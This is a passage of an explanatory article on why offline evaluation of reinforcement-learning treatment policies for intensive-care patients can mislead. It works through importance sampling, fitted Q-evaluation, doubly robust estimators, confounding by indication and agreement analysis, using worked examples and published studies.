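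*Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, by Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, shows how misleading the resulting estimates can be. They used records of 7,281 patients from MIMIC-IV and the usual reward of ±100 for survival or death. They split the data at random 40 times, each time learning a policy for ventilator settings from the training set and evaluating it on the remaining patients. The estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 points, and 47.5% of the policies showed no improvement over clinicians. Reporting only the best of the 40 would have suggested a large improvement. Volkers and colleagues write that the developers of the AI Clinician based their conclusion on a best policy chosen in this way.

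One policy's high estimated value looked reliable when the researchers repeated the estimate on 1,000 random resamples of the test patients. But two of the 1,457 patients carried 46% and 25% of the total weight, enough to put the effective sample size below four. Without these two, the estimates varied more and their lower limit fell. Resampling had understated the uncertainty because it only reuses patients in the data, so it cannot show how other matching patients would have changed the estimate.

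Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that allow more than one treatment in each state. Suppose clinicians give one treatment 70% of the time and another 30%, and the original recommendation is always to give the more common one. Changing the policy to give it 85% of the time raises the effective sample size for 10,000 patients over 18 steps from 16 to about 1,600. The estimate is much more precise, but it applies to a policy only halfway between current practice and the original recommendation.

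Another option is to penalise a policy during training for differing from clinicians' treatment. Volkers and colleagues found that this made the estimates more reliable, but none of their policies consistently did better than clinicians. They also trained policies to have a large effective sample size. These policies achieved that without moving closer to clinicians' treatment, and the method worked less well on new patients than penalising the difference directly. This resembles reward exploitation, with a reliability measure in place of the reward.

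### How withholding treatment can look best

Having few patients whose treatment matched the policy is a more serious problem because the errors can be systematic as well as random. Patients who match a harmful policy may be healthier than the rest, which would make the policy appear to save lives.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 are critical. Under the doctors' treatment, 5% of the mildly ill and 50% of the critical patients die, so overall mortality is 14%. A new policy treats the mildly ill exactly as the doctors do but gives critical patients no treatment. 90% of the critical patients would then die, so the policy's true mortality would be 22%.

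Doctors withhold treatment from a critical patient only 1% of the time at each step. Over two steps, one critical patient in 10,000 matches the policy, so the 200 in the data almost certainly include none. All of them get a weight of zero, so their deaths don't count towards the estimate. Weighted importance sampling then uses only the mildly ill patients and estimates mortality at 5%. The policy appears to prevent almost two-thirds of the deaths, when it would increase them by more than half.

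In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) argue against trusting off-policy evaluation in sepsis, partly because critical patients who die account for most of the negative rewards, and a policy that withholds their treatment removes them from the calculation.

Gottesman and colleagues observed the effect in real records. They compared four sepsis policies by weighted per-decision importance sampling, and the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor appeared to be the best because the patients who matched it were those who had needed neither. The danger is realistic, since the policies they learned also tended to recommend very little treatment for patients with the highest SOFA scores. Almost all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died, so the learning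 algorithm overrated minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them. The estimator can fail to detect this mistake because it also lacks data on such patients receiving little treatment.

### Errors in the model of clinicians' choices

The examples so far assume that researchers know $\pi_b$, the probability that doctors chose each treatment. In practice they have to estimate it, and small errors multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.70 at each of 18 steps and the estimate is 0.65, the weight is too large by a factor of (0.70/0.65)¹⁸, or about 3.8. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that affects every patient equally, but not one that is larger for some patients.

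The model therefore has to be well calibrated, meaning that doctors choose a treatment in about 20% of the cases where the model gives it a 20% probability. A model can predict the most likely treatment well and still get these probabilities wrong. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that in a simple navigation task with 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

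They then compared models of sepsis treatment, using an error measure that runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. A neural network had an error of 0.21 for patients with SOFA scores below 5 and 0.43 for those with scores of 14 or more. A simpler method, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients, had errors of 0.13 and 0.20. The comparison is biased towards the simpler method, because the researchers also used similar patients to define the correct probabilities. Still, the neural network did worst for the sickest patients, whose treatment matters most and for whom there is least data.

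The researchers avoided this problem in a second test by splitting the patients into two groups. They used one group's records to estimate the value of the other group's treatment, which they could also calculate directly from that other group's recorded returns. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, weighted importance sampling had a mean squared error of 2.04 with the similar-patient model and 4.65 with the neural network. This is good evidence that better probabilities improve the estimate, at least when the two policies are fairly close.

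Adjusting a model's probabilities after training does not always help. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied a standard correction to their model of sepsis treatment, and it moved more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The weights are calculated by dividing by these probabilities, so the largest weights became larger.

Medical statisticians have another test for such a model. If its probabilities are right, reweighting should make groups of patients who received different treatments similar in age, blood pressure and other measurements, much as randomisation would. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this test to the usual sepsis problem with 18 steps and 25 actions. The groups failed the usual threshold for similarity. On test data, reweighting made them more alike only for the first two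 steps, or the first four when the actions covered fluid alone. At later steps, the weights became so large that some calculations exceeded the range of numbers the computer could store.

Researchers often cap the largest weights to reduce the variance. But after enough steps every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the check is the same as the unweighted comparison. This is why the groups in this study appeared to become more similar as the stay went on when the weights were capped. Dividing by the sum of the weights gave similar false reassurance, because eventually hardly any two patients had received the same sequence of treatments.

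Spear and colleagues do not settle whether the model of doctors' choices is wrong or the check is too noisy for long treatments. The check is also more demanding than evaluating one policy, because it compares many treatment sequences. But they conclude that existing studies cannot count as statistically robust under either explanation. This is fair, because a study that relies on these weights needs some evidence that they are right.

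### Predicting the return instead

Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, needs neither the weights nor a model of doctors' choices. It works like the fitted Q-iteration that many optimisers use, but it evaluates a given policy instead of searching for the best one. In the target for each row, the average value of the treatments that the policy would give replaces the maximum:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\, Q_k(s'_i, a')$$

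Once the values converge to an estimate $\hat Q^\pi$, the policy's estimated value is the average over the $N$ patients' first states:

$$\hat J_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_{i,0})\, \hat Q^\pi(s_{i,0}, a)$$

FQE learns from every row, which keeps the variance low. Even a patient whose treatment agreed with the policy for only three steps provides information about those steps. Spear and colleagues cite large simulation studies in which FQE had lower errors than other methods.

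Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can give biased estimates because it assumes that the recorded patient state is complete, that the fitted function can represent the true values, and that the records include enough similar patients who received the treatments the policy recommends. If the policy recommends a dose that doctors hardly ever gave, FQE is subject to the same extrapolation error as Q-learning, and adding patients who received the usual treatment can make the wrong estimate look more precise. Evaluating the policy on separate patients prevents it from benefiting from chance errors in the training data, but does not help when a dose is missing from both sets.

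Gottesman and colleagues give an example of this bias with a related method, which models patients' responses and calculates the policy's value in that model. The estimates varied little, but some were around 70. If nobody died and stays were of the usual length, a policy would score about 51. A score of 70 would therefore mean that nobody died and that the average stay was about half as long as usual. This method has no weights or matching patients to inspect, so only this kind of arithmetic can show that the result is implausible.

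### Combining the two approaches

Doubly robust estimation starts with a predicted value and uses importance weights to correct it. For each patient, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$\hat J_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} \left( r_t + \gamma\, \hat J_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

Here $\hat V(s_t)$ is the predicted value of the state under the new policy, and $\hat J$ is zero after the last step. The policy's estimated value is the average of $\hat J_0$ over all patients.

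In the example with 100 patients, suppose the fitted function predicts that 80% survive with the high dose. That would be 16 of the 20 patients who received it, but only 15 survived. With a weight of 5, the shortfall of one survivor lowers the estimate by 5 × 1 / 100, or five percentage points, to 75%.

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it needs only the predictions or the weights to be right. The corrections average zero if the predictions are right, and they remove the bias in the predictions if the weights are right. Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole returns. But if both the predictions and the weights are wrong, the estimate can have the bias of one and the variance of the other.

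In their sepsis evaluation, Gottesman and colleagues estimated a higher value for the learned policy than for the doctors' treatment when they used a weighted doubly robust estimator, and the estimates varied fairly little. The advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling, which leaves out the fitted model and its overly optimistic predictions. Unweighted versions of the estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

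### How the choice of estimator changes the ranking

Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how much these choices matter by comparing ten sepsis policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients and with three rewards. With five runs of each comparison, this made 17,550 evaluations. Four policies came from reinforcement learning and one imitated doctors. The other five were deliberately simple, such as random doses, no drugs or the maximum dose for everyone, and no sensible estimator should rate them above doctors' treatment.

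The table shows some of the results for all test patients. The reward subtracts points for abnormal vital signs and death, so the best possible score is zero. The doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
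| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Random doses score higher than doctors, CQL and BCQ under weighted importance sampling. The doubly robust estimates are even less believable, since every policy in the table scores far above the doctors, and giving everyone the maximum dose scores close to perfect. Even the program that imitates doctors is estimated to score about four points higher than they do. DQN scores best by both methods, but its agreement with doctors' choices was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation program.

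The ranking also depended on the reward. DQN came first most often with the reward in the table, and CQL with a reward for survival alone. With a reward based on SOFA and lactate, the imitation program came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy. A single case in which an estimator ranks random doses above doctors' doses is enough to show that its ranking cannot be trusted without further checks, even though the study uses only one dataset and counting first places ignores how close the results are.

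Luo and colleagues found a more promising result in one group of patients whose condition improved quickly but unevenly. CQL had an estimated value of −1.90 in this group, compared with −3.41 for doctors, and agreed with doctors' choices slightly more often than the imitation program did. The researchers see this as a sign that reinforcement learning may help particular patients. The evidence is weak, because this is one of 12 subgroups and random doses also had a higher estimated value than doctors' choices in it, at −3.14.

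More recent studies often report several estimators side by side. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, found that their policy did better than clinicians by all three of theirs:

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
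| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The clinicians' column is a reason for doubt despite the agreement. Researchers can calculate the value of the treatment that patients actually received by averaging the recorded returns, so it should not depend on the estimator. Here the reported value differs by about nine points between methods, many times the supposed improvement. Either at least one method has a large error, or the methods do not measure the same return. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* also pairs weighted importance sampling with FQE. Its estimates varied substantially, and the confidence intervals of the different learning methods overlapped.

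Some researchers convert a policy's estimated value into a death rate, which is easier to understand but no more certain. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) learned a policy for tube feeding in intensive care. They used the relationship between returns and deaths in the records to convert its estimated value into a death rate of 18.8%, compared with 22.8% under clinicians. They give a margin of one percentage point. If the estimated value is too high, the estimated death rate will be too low.

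### Comparing doses with outcomes

Because of these difficulties, many studies, including the one on CN-PR, check whether patients did worse when their doses differed more from the policy's recommendations. A plot of mortality against this difference is often U-shaped. Mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, which seems to support the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for random doses and for no treatment, and both curves were also U-shaped. For vasopressors, they could not distinguish the three policies. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so deaths increase with the distance from zero. The usual dose categories add to the problem because most doses are small and a few are very large, which puts the typical dose in every category but the highest close to zero on the plot. Unless a policy recommends the highest category, its curve looks almost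 the same as the curve for no treatment.

In the tube-feeding study, mortality was higher when treatment differed more from the learned policy, but not when it differed more from a random policy. This rules out the simplest version of the artefact, although patients who cannot tolerate normal feeding may still explain the result.

### When the outcome is a person's own judgement

The records include survival, but some of the benefit to patients depends on how they feel about their treatment. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* with four people who had Parkinson's disease. Electrodes in each person's brain delivered small electrical pulses to reduce symptoms, and a policy adjusted the strength of the pulses every two seconds.

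The programmed reward penalised strong pulses, which drain the battery, and a pattern of brain activity associated with the disease. Human feedback came only at the end of a session. Half of it was the patient's satisfaction, rated from 1 to 10, and the rest came from tests of hand speed and tremor.

Such feedback is harder to estimate than the programmed reward. A computer can calculate the programmed reward for any state and treatment, but a rating exists only for a session that a patient has experienced. The rating can also depend on mood, expectations and other things that the state does not include. It comes after at least 300 decisions and does not show which of them mattered. Even if two policies had a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, only about 5% of 300-decision sessions would match throughout.

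The programmed reward was also a poor substitute for human feedback. The researchers compared six policies for each patient, and the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.28 to −0.60. They explain the negative sign by saying that the programmed reward consists only of penalties, but a correlation does not depend on whether the values are above or below zero. Unless they entered the penalties as positive amounts, policies with better programmed rewards tended to get worse feedback. With six policies per patient, this could be chance, but it gives no reason to estimate the programmed reward in place of the feedback.

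Gao and colleagues split each session's feedback into rewards for individual steps, then apply the usual estimators. These rewards must add up to the session's feedback, and similar moments in different sessions should get similar rewards. Splitting the feedback makes per-decision importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) more useful, but it involves a guess, because many splits fit the recorded sessions equally well and can give different totals for a new policy.

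The researchers could check their estimates because they had also tested each policy on the patients for more than 100 minutes. With all four types of estimator, their method had smaller errors and ranked the policies better than assigning the feedback to the last step. It was not much better at picking the best policy, partly because clinicians had already excluded policies that might cause harm, and some of the remaining policies performed almost equally well. The method may be less accurate for unscreened policies, and four patients are too few to establish how well it works for others.

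### What a sound report would include

No single number can show that an untried policy is good, but a report can give readers enough information to recognise an unreliable estimate:

- **The outcome.** The report should estimate survival or another recorded outcome separately from the learned reward, and use the same measure for every policy.
- **The patients behind the estimate.** Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights. Readers need the effective sample size, the share of the largest weights, and the severity and length of stay of the patients who carry them.
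- **The model of doctors' choices.** Volkers and colleagues want a check of its calibration to become standard. The results should cover the sickest patients separately, because an average can hide large errors in their treatment probabilities.
- **More than one kind of estimator.** Importance sampling and FQE make different errors, so a disagreement between them is informative. Each method should also reproduce the doctors' known average return.
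- **Simple policies for comparison.** Luo and colleagues recommend including random doses, no treatment, maximum doses and a program that imitates doctors. If an obviously bad policy beats the doctors, the estimator has failed.
- **The number of policies tried.** Researchers should choose the final policy on one set of patients and evaluate it once on another, with an interval that reflects the effective sample size.
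- **Treatments without support.** The report should state how often the policy recommends them, and give bounds instead of a single value where the records contain too little data.

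## Biases that off-policy evaluation cannot detect

A study could follow all of these recommendations and still favour the wrong treatment, because off-policy evaluation cannot detect errors or omissions in the recorded states, treatments and rewards. If the records omit why doctors gave a drug or pair the drug with the wrong blood pressure reading, or if the reward is wrong, more patients and a better estimator will make the estimate more precise but will not correct it.

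### A drug that helps everyone but looks harmful

Confounding by indication can make a treatment look harmful because doctors give it mostly to sicker patients, for reasons that the records omit. In the following invented example, a drug lowers mortality among both mildly and severely ill patients:

| Patients | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 4 (4%) | 700 | 42 (6%) |
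| Severely ill | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| All | 250 | 64 (25.6%) | 750 | 67 (8.9%) |

If all 1,000 patients received the drug, 112 would die, and if none did, 148 would die. But doctors gave it to three-quarters of the severely ill and only one in eight of the mildly ill, so mortality is almost three times as high among patients who received the drug as among those who did not.

Off-policy evaluation gets this right if the patient's state includes severity. To estimate the effect of giving everyone the drug, importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 8 if mildly ill and 1.33 if severely ill. The estimate is 8 × 4 + 1.33 × 60, or 112 deaths. If the state leaves out severity, every treated patient has a weight of 4, and the estimate rises to 4 × 64, or 256 deaths. The estimate for giving nobody the drug falls from 148 deaths to 89, so withholding the drug appears far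 better even though it is the worse policy.

The other estimators are biased in the same way. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates that 25.6% of treated patients die and applies this figure to everyone. Doubly robust estimation starts from the same prediction, and its correction is zero because the prediction matches the treated patients' average outcome.

The usual checks do not help much either. The effective sample size for giving everyone the drug is 250, large enough not to raise concern. The model of doctors' choices is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each patient a 25% probability of treatment and 25% of patients received it. With 100 times as many patients, the standard error would fall from about 2.8 percentage points to 0.3, but the estimate would stay near 25.6%. Giving nobody the drug would appear to result in lower mortality than the 13.1% among the doctors' patients, but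 only someone who already knew that the drug works would recognise this as a sign of bias.

*Ventilatory Parameters and Adjunctive Therapies Associated with ICU Mortality in Severe Pneumonia* found similar patterns in real records from patients' first ten days on a ventilator. In its main model, mortality was higher among patients who received steroids, muscle-paralysing drugs or a higher PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The researchers caution that doctors prefer these treatments for the sickest patients. A program rewarded for survival could learn from such records to avoid all three, even if they do no harm.

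The bias can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. When doctors and relatives agree that a patient is dying, they may stop vasopressors and provide only comfort care. If the records do not include the decision to provide only comfort care, stopping the vasopressors appears to cause the death.

### How much hidden severity would change the result

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a result. One version limits how far a patient's true odds of treatment can be from the odds that researchers estimate from the records:

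$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\text{true odds of treatment}}{\text{estimated odds of treatment}} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden factor, and with $\Gamma = 2$ the true odds could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In the example without severity, the estimated odds are 1 to 3 for every patient, so a treated patient's weight could be anything from $1 + 3/\Gamma$ to $1 + 3\Gamma$. Mortality with the drug is lowest if the patients who died have the smallest possible weight and the survivors the largest, and highest if it is the other way round. A similar calculation works for untreated patients. With weighted importance sampling, the ranges are:

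| $\Gamma$ | Estimated mortality, drug for everyone | Estimated mortality, drug for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| 1.5 | 15.8% to 38.7% | 7.4% to 10.7% |
| 2 | 10.9% to 49.1% | 6.4% to 12.3% |
| 9 | 1.6% to 87.8% | 2.5% to 27.5% |

At $\Gamma = 1.5$ the drug still looks harmful, because the two ranges do not overlap. At $\Gamma = 2$ they overlap, so the records no longer show which policy is better. A hidden factor that doubles the odds of treatment is quite plausible in intensive care, so researchers who calculated these ranges would have good reason not to reject the drug.

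But researchers cannot learn the right value of $\Gamma$ from the analysis. In this example it is 9, because the true odds of treatment for severely ill patients are 3 to 1, and at that value the ranges are too wide to be useful. Researchers can roughly gauge $\Gamma$ from the factors they recorded, for instance by checking how much the estimated odds change when they leave lactate out of the model, but a hidden factor may be stronger than any recorded one.

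The ranges are wider for long treatments, because errors of up to a factor of 1.1 at each of 18 steps can multiply to a factor of about 5.6 in the total weight. This kind of sensitivity analysis also covers only hidden reasons for treatment, and assumes that the times and rewards in the data are correct.

### Treatments paired with the wrong measurements

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 80 mmHg until eight in the morning and falls to 55 by nine. A doctor starts a vasopressor at ten past nine. Two more readings before noon are 75 and 77, and the average for the next four hours is 78. In a table with four-hour rows, the row from eight to noon contains the drug and an average pressure of 69. Researchers can pair the drug with the pressure in the same row or in the previous one, and both distort its effect:

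| Pairing | Pressure before treatment | Pressure after treatment | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual times | 55 | 75 | +20 |
| Same row | 69 | 78 | +9 |
| Previous row | 80 | 69 | −11 |

Pairing within the same row causes look-ahead bias, because the state already includes some of the drug's effect. It also gives the policy information that the doctor did not have at ten past nine. Pairing with the previous row avoids this, and Frost and colleagues describe it as the recommended remedy. But it can reverse cause and effect, and it produced the reversals they found in MIMIC-IV. Shorter rows help only partly, since reversals were already common with one-hour rows. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

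Off-policy evaluation cannot detect these errors because it uses the same rows. In Frost and colleagues' simulated insulin trial, FQE greatly overestimated the policies trained on two-hour or four-hour rows. When the data kept the original decision times, FQE's estimates for the policies trained with implicit and conservative Q-learning were reasonably accurate, so FQE itself was not the main problem. Frost and colleagues suggest that the algorithms choose treatments that look good in the distorted data, and that FQE overrates these treatments because of the same distortion.

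The experiment does not separate the effect of wrong pairing from that of the detail lost through averaging. It does show that an accurate estimate does not guarantee a good policy. In another version of the data, the researchers filled the gaps so that there was a decision every ten minutes. FQE was again reasonably accurate, but most policies trained on these data did no better than the simulated clinician. One possible reason is that a two-hour infusion becomes 12 separate decisions, and at each one the policy can make a mistake that leads to an unfamiliar state.

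Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times and using a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps can have different lengths. For fitted Q-iteration, the target becomes

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma^{\Delta_i} \max_{a'} Q_k(s'_i, a')$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the time until the next decision. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per hour, the value of the next state counts for 90% if the decision comes after two hours and 74% if it comes after six. In the simulation, policies trained this way on the original times clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Few medical projects do anything similar. Of the seven studies in Frost and colleagues' review that had not resampled their data, three had regular data to begin with, three treated irregular visits as equally spaced, and only one modelled the irregular times.

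The benefit may differ in a hospital, because the simulated intervals were random. Doctors check patients more often when they are worried about them, so the timing reflects severity. Even exact times can mislead if a database records a blood test when the nurse took the sample but the doctor saw the result an hour later.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun compared several step lengths and found the best and most stable overall performance with steps of one or two hours and a static behaviour policy. This is a reason to question the customary four hours, although trends across step lengths changed with the learning setup. Hourly steps would also turn 18 decisions into 72, which increases the variance of importance sampling.

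### Grading a policy with its own reward

Even with perfectly aligned data, a policy's score is unreliable if it depends on a faulty reward. When researchers use the same learned reward to train and evaluate a policy, reward errors that lead the policy to choose worse treatments also raise its score.

A study of ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel inflammation that alternates between flares and remission, illustrates this circular scoring. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) wanted to learn whether to give a patient reduced, standard or intensified herbal treatment. They had data on 4,141 intervals between scheduled clinic visits, and the reward was the gain in remission status by the next visit. They fitted a model, $\hat Q(s,a)$, that predicts the reward from the treatment and six facts about the patient, including adherence to medication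 and calprotectin, a stool protein that indicates inflammation.

Their policy chooses the treatment with the highest $\hat Q$ after subtracting a penalty for the burden of treatment, which is larger when the disease is quiet. They then estimated the value of each policy as

$$\hat V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s, \pi(s))\right]$$

The evaluation therefore scores treatments with the same $\hat Q$ that the policy uses to choose them. Without the penalty, the policy would choose the treatment with the highest $\hat Q$ in every state, so it could never score below the clinicians, even if $\hat Q$ were pure noise. If all three treatments were equally good and the predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy would appear to gain about 0.42 per visit. With the penalty, a high score is no longer guaranteed, but overestimating the value of a chosen treatment still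 raises the policy's score.

The learned policy had an estimated value of 0.552, compared with 0.063 for clinicians. Random choices scored 0.061, so by this measure clinicians showed no skill in matching treatment to patients. That could be true, or the model may lack information that clinicians used. Intensifying treatment for everyone scored highest, at 0.864. Li and colleagues reject this policy because it ignores the burden of treatment, so their own policy's advantage over it depends on the penalty they chose.

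The published margin of error for the learned policy, 0.018, does not include errors in $\hat Q$. The paper does not state the reward's scale, so readers cannot convert the improvement of 0.489 into a number of patients kept in remission. The scale is unlikely to be +1 for entering remission and −1 for leaving it, because always intensifying treatment would then have to bring patients into remission at 86% or more of visits, in a study that enrolled patients already in remission.

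A reward for gains also introduces a bias. A patient in a flare can gain remission, while a patient already in remission can only keep or lose it. Li and colleagues found that more intensive treatment was associated with greater gains, and point out that sicker patients receive it more often. Because some flares subside by themselves, this confounding by indication may make intensive treatment look more effective than it is. The model can partly correct for this because it includes disease activity.

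A better evaluation would fit the reward model on some patients and test the policy on others, so that chance errors in the training data could not raise the score. Errors that recur in every group of patients would remain, so the researchers would also need an outcome that does not depend on $\hat Q$. They had recorded one such outcome, relapse within 52 weeks, for all 1,181 patients in their main dataset, and could use importance sampling to estimate the relapse rate under the policy. This estimate would not automatically improve if $\hat Q$ exaggerated the benefit of stronger herbs.

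The study did use a separate model to predict relapse, and tested it on 96 patients from another hospital. This test supports the model's predictions but provides no evidence about the treatment policy.

Relapse within 52 weeks still depends partly on treatment decisions, because the study defines relapse partly by whether the patient needed stronger treatment. A bowel examination by someone who did not know the patient's treatment would be a better measure. A second reward is a weaker substitute. In medR, for example, language models wrote both the training reward and the scoring reward, and may have made the same mistakes in both. Even a perfectly measured outcome would not remove confounding by indication, because doctors would still have chosen the patients' treatments.

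Some studies check estimated values against outcomes but still do not test the choice of treatment. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* trained a policy for fluids and vasopressors on 34,186 surgeries and tested it on 15,835 others. Where doctors' treatments had a higher estimated return, fewer patients had kidney injuries in the three days after surgery. This shows that the estimates contain information about risk, but the information may be about the patients. An estimated value combines two parts:

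$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the patient's state and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of one treatment over the policy's usual choice in that state. Suppose two treatments are worth 90 and 88 for a healthy patient and 40 and 38 for a frail one. If the model ranked the treatments in the wrong order for both patients, high values would still be associated with fewer kidney injuries, because healthy patients have fewer of them. A more relevant test would compare patients with a similar $V(s)$ who received treatments with different advantages, although confounding by indication could still bias the comparison.

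### Comparing patients whose care resembled the policy

Agreement analysis does not use estimated values. Researchers divide patients, or single visits, by whether the recorded treatment resembled the policy's recommendation, and compare outcomes. The check for CN-PR was a version of this that used the distance between doses. The results are easy to understand, but the two groups may differ in many ways besides treatment.

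The invented example from the beginning of this section shows how misleading the comparison can be. The next table applies it to three policies:

| Policy | True mortality if everyone followed it | Recorded mortality where care agreed | Recorded mortality where care differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 11.2% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Drug for the severely ill only | 12.8% | 12.0% | 19.3% |
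| Drug for nobody | 14.8% | 8.9% | 25.6% |

Agreement analysis reverses the correct ranking of the three policies. Patients whose care agreed with the worst policy did best because nearly all of them were mildly ill. For a single decision, agreement analysis amounts to importance sampling without the weights, which could correct for severity if the records included it.

Li and colleagues also used this method. At the 1,165 visits where treatment agreed with their policy, 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit, compared with 59.6% at the 2,903 visits where it differed. Treatment agreed with the policy at 29% of visits, less than the third expected from a random choice among three treatments. The policy could choose only levels of treatment that clinicians had used, which Li and colleagues argue limited extrapolation, but a level that is common overall may be rare for a particular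 kind of patient.

Severity alone does not easily explain this result. The policy recommends intensified treatment in most cases, ranging from 47% in the third of patients with the lowest calprotectin to 89% in the third with the highest. Agreement therefore usually means that the clinician intensified treatment. Clinicians do this more often for sicker patients, so severity should have lowered remission in the agreeing group. The herbs may have helped, but the patients may also have differed in how well they took their medicine, which was the strongest predictor of relapse in the study's other model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may be a sign of better-managed patients.

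The comparison is also partly circular, because it covers 4,068 of the 4,141 steps used to train the reward model. If the model fitted some chance outcomes in those data, the policy would tend to recommend whatever treatment happened to precede remission. This would raise the remission rate where the care given matched the policy's recommendation. A comparison on new patients would avoid this problem.

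Better designs can remove some of the other problems. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* studied two ways of supporting breathing before a patient needs a tube in the windpipe. A model recommended one of the two when the patient's predicted risk first crossed a threshold, and the researchers checked whether the first treatment given afterwards matched the recommendation. Fixing the moment of comparison prevents the length of a stay from affecting agreement, as it can when researchers count matching decisions over a whole stay.

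The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, SOFA score and predicted risk. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had better outcomes at both medical centres, but the researchers "explicitly do not claim causality". This caution is justified, because two patients with the same SOFA score can differ in ways obvious at the bedside. A doctor may choose a treatment because one of them looks exhausted, and the five adjustments would not correct for this.

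VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, has produced one of the most impressive results of this kind. It learned from recorded trajectories and incorporates the preferences of intensivists, the doctors who run intensive care units. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, summarises the study in a Nonalgorithmic post, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The researchers used 3,002 patients to develop the system, 283 from the Seoul hospital for internal validation and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic for external validation.

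According to Nonalgorithmic, patients had more ventilator-free days (usually defined as days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28) when their recorded settings were closer to VentPilot's advice. After weighting, the difference was 5.0 days in the Seoul group and 3.1 at the Mayo Clinic. VentPilot did not guide any of these patients' treatment.

Severity could produce such a difference even if the settings had no effect. Suppose that, under any settings, patients who are easy to treat have 20 ventilator-free days and difficult ones have 10. If 80% of the patients whose care resembled the recommendations were easy to treat, compared with 30% of the others, the averages would be 18 and 13 days, a difference of 5.0. The researchers weighted the patients, so an imbalance this large would have to come from factors that the weights missed, which seems unlikely. But patients who die usually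 count as having no ventilator-free days, so outcomes can differ by much more than ten days. If easy and difficult patients differed by 20 days, an imbalance of 25 percentage points would produce the same result. Hidden severity could also explain only part of the difference.

Including intensivists' preferences may help the system reflect aims that recorded outcomes miss, but it adds another possible explanation for better outcomes. The settings these doctors prefer may be more common in well-staffed units or under experienced colleagues, whose patients may do better for other reasons. VentPilot also scored higher than the clinicians under FQE, but Nonalgorithmic points out that this is a separate result, measured in units of the study's reward rather than ventilator-free days.

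The external result makes chance a less likely explanation. It is weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic may depart from standard settings for the same kinds of difficult patients. If so, the same bias would affect the results from both hospitals, and adding a third hospital would not remove it.

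## From offline estimates to tests on patients

Collecting more records does not remove a bias that all the records share, so researchers eventually have to test the policy in a hospital. They can first run it on live data without showing clinicians its recommendations, then let it give advice that clinicians may override, and finally evaluate it in a controlled trial.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao ranks the evidence for a treatment policy in six levels. The first four rely on existing data, simulation and clinical knowledge, and the last two come from following patients forward in time.

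| Rung | What researchers do | What this adds to the rung below |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Justify the states, treatments and reward | Shows whether the decision problem makes clinical sense |
| Identification | Check support, confounding, missing data and timing | Shows whether the records can answer the question |
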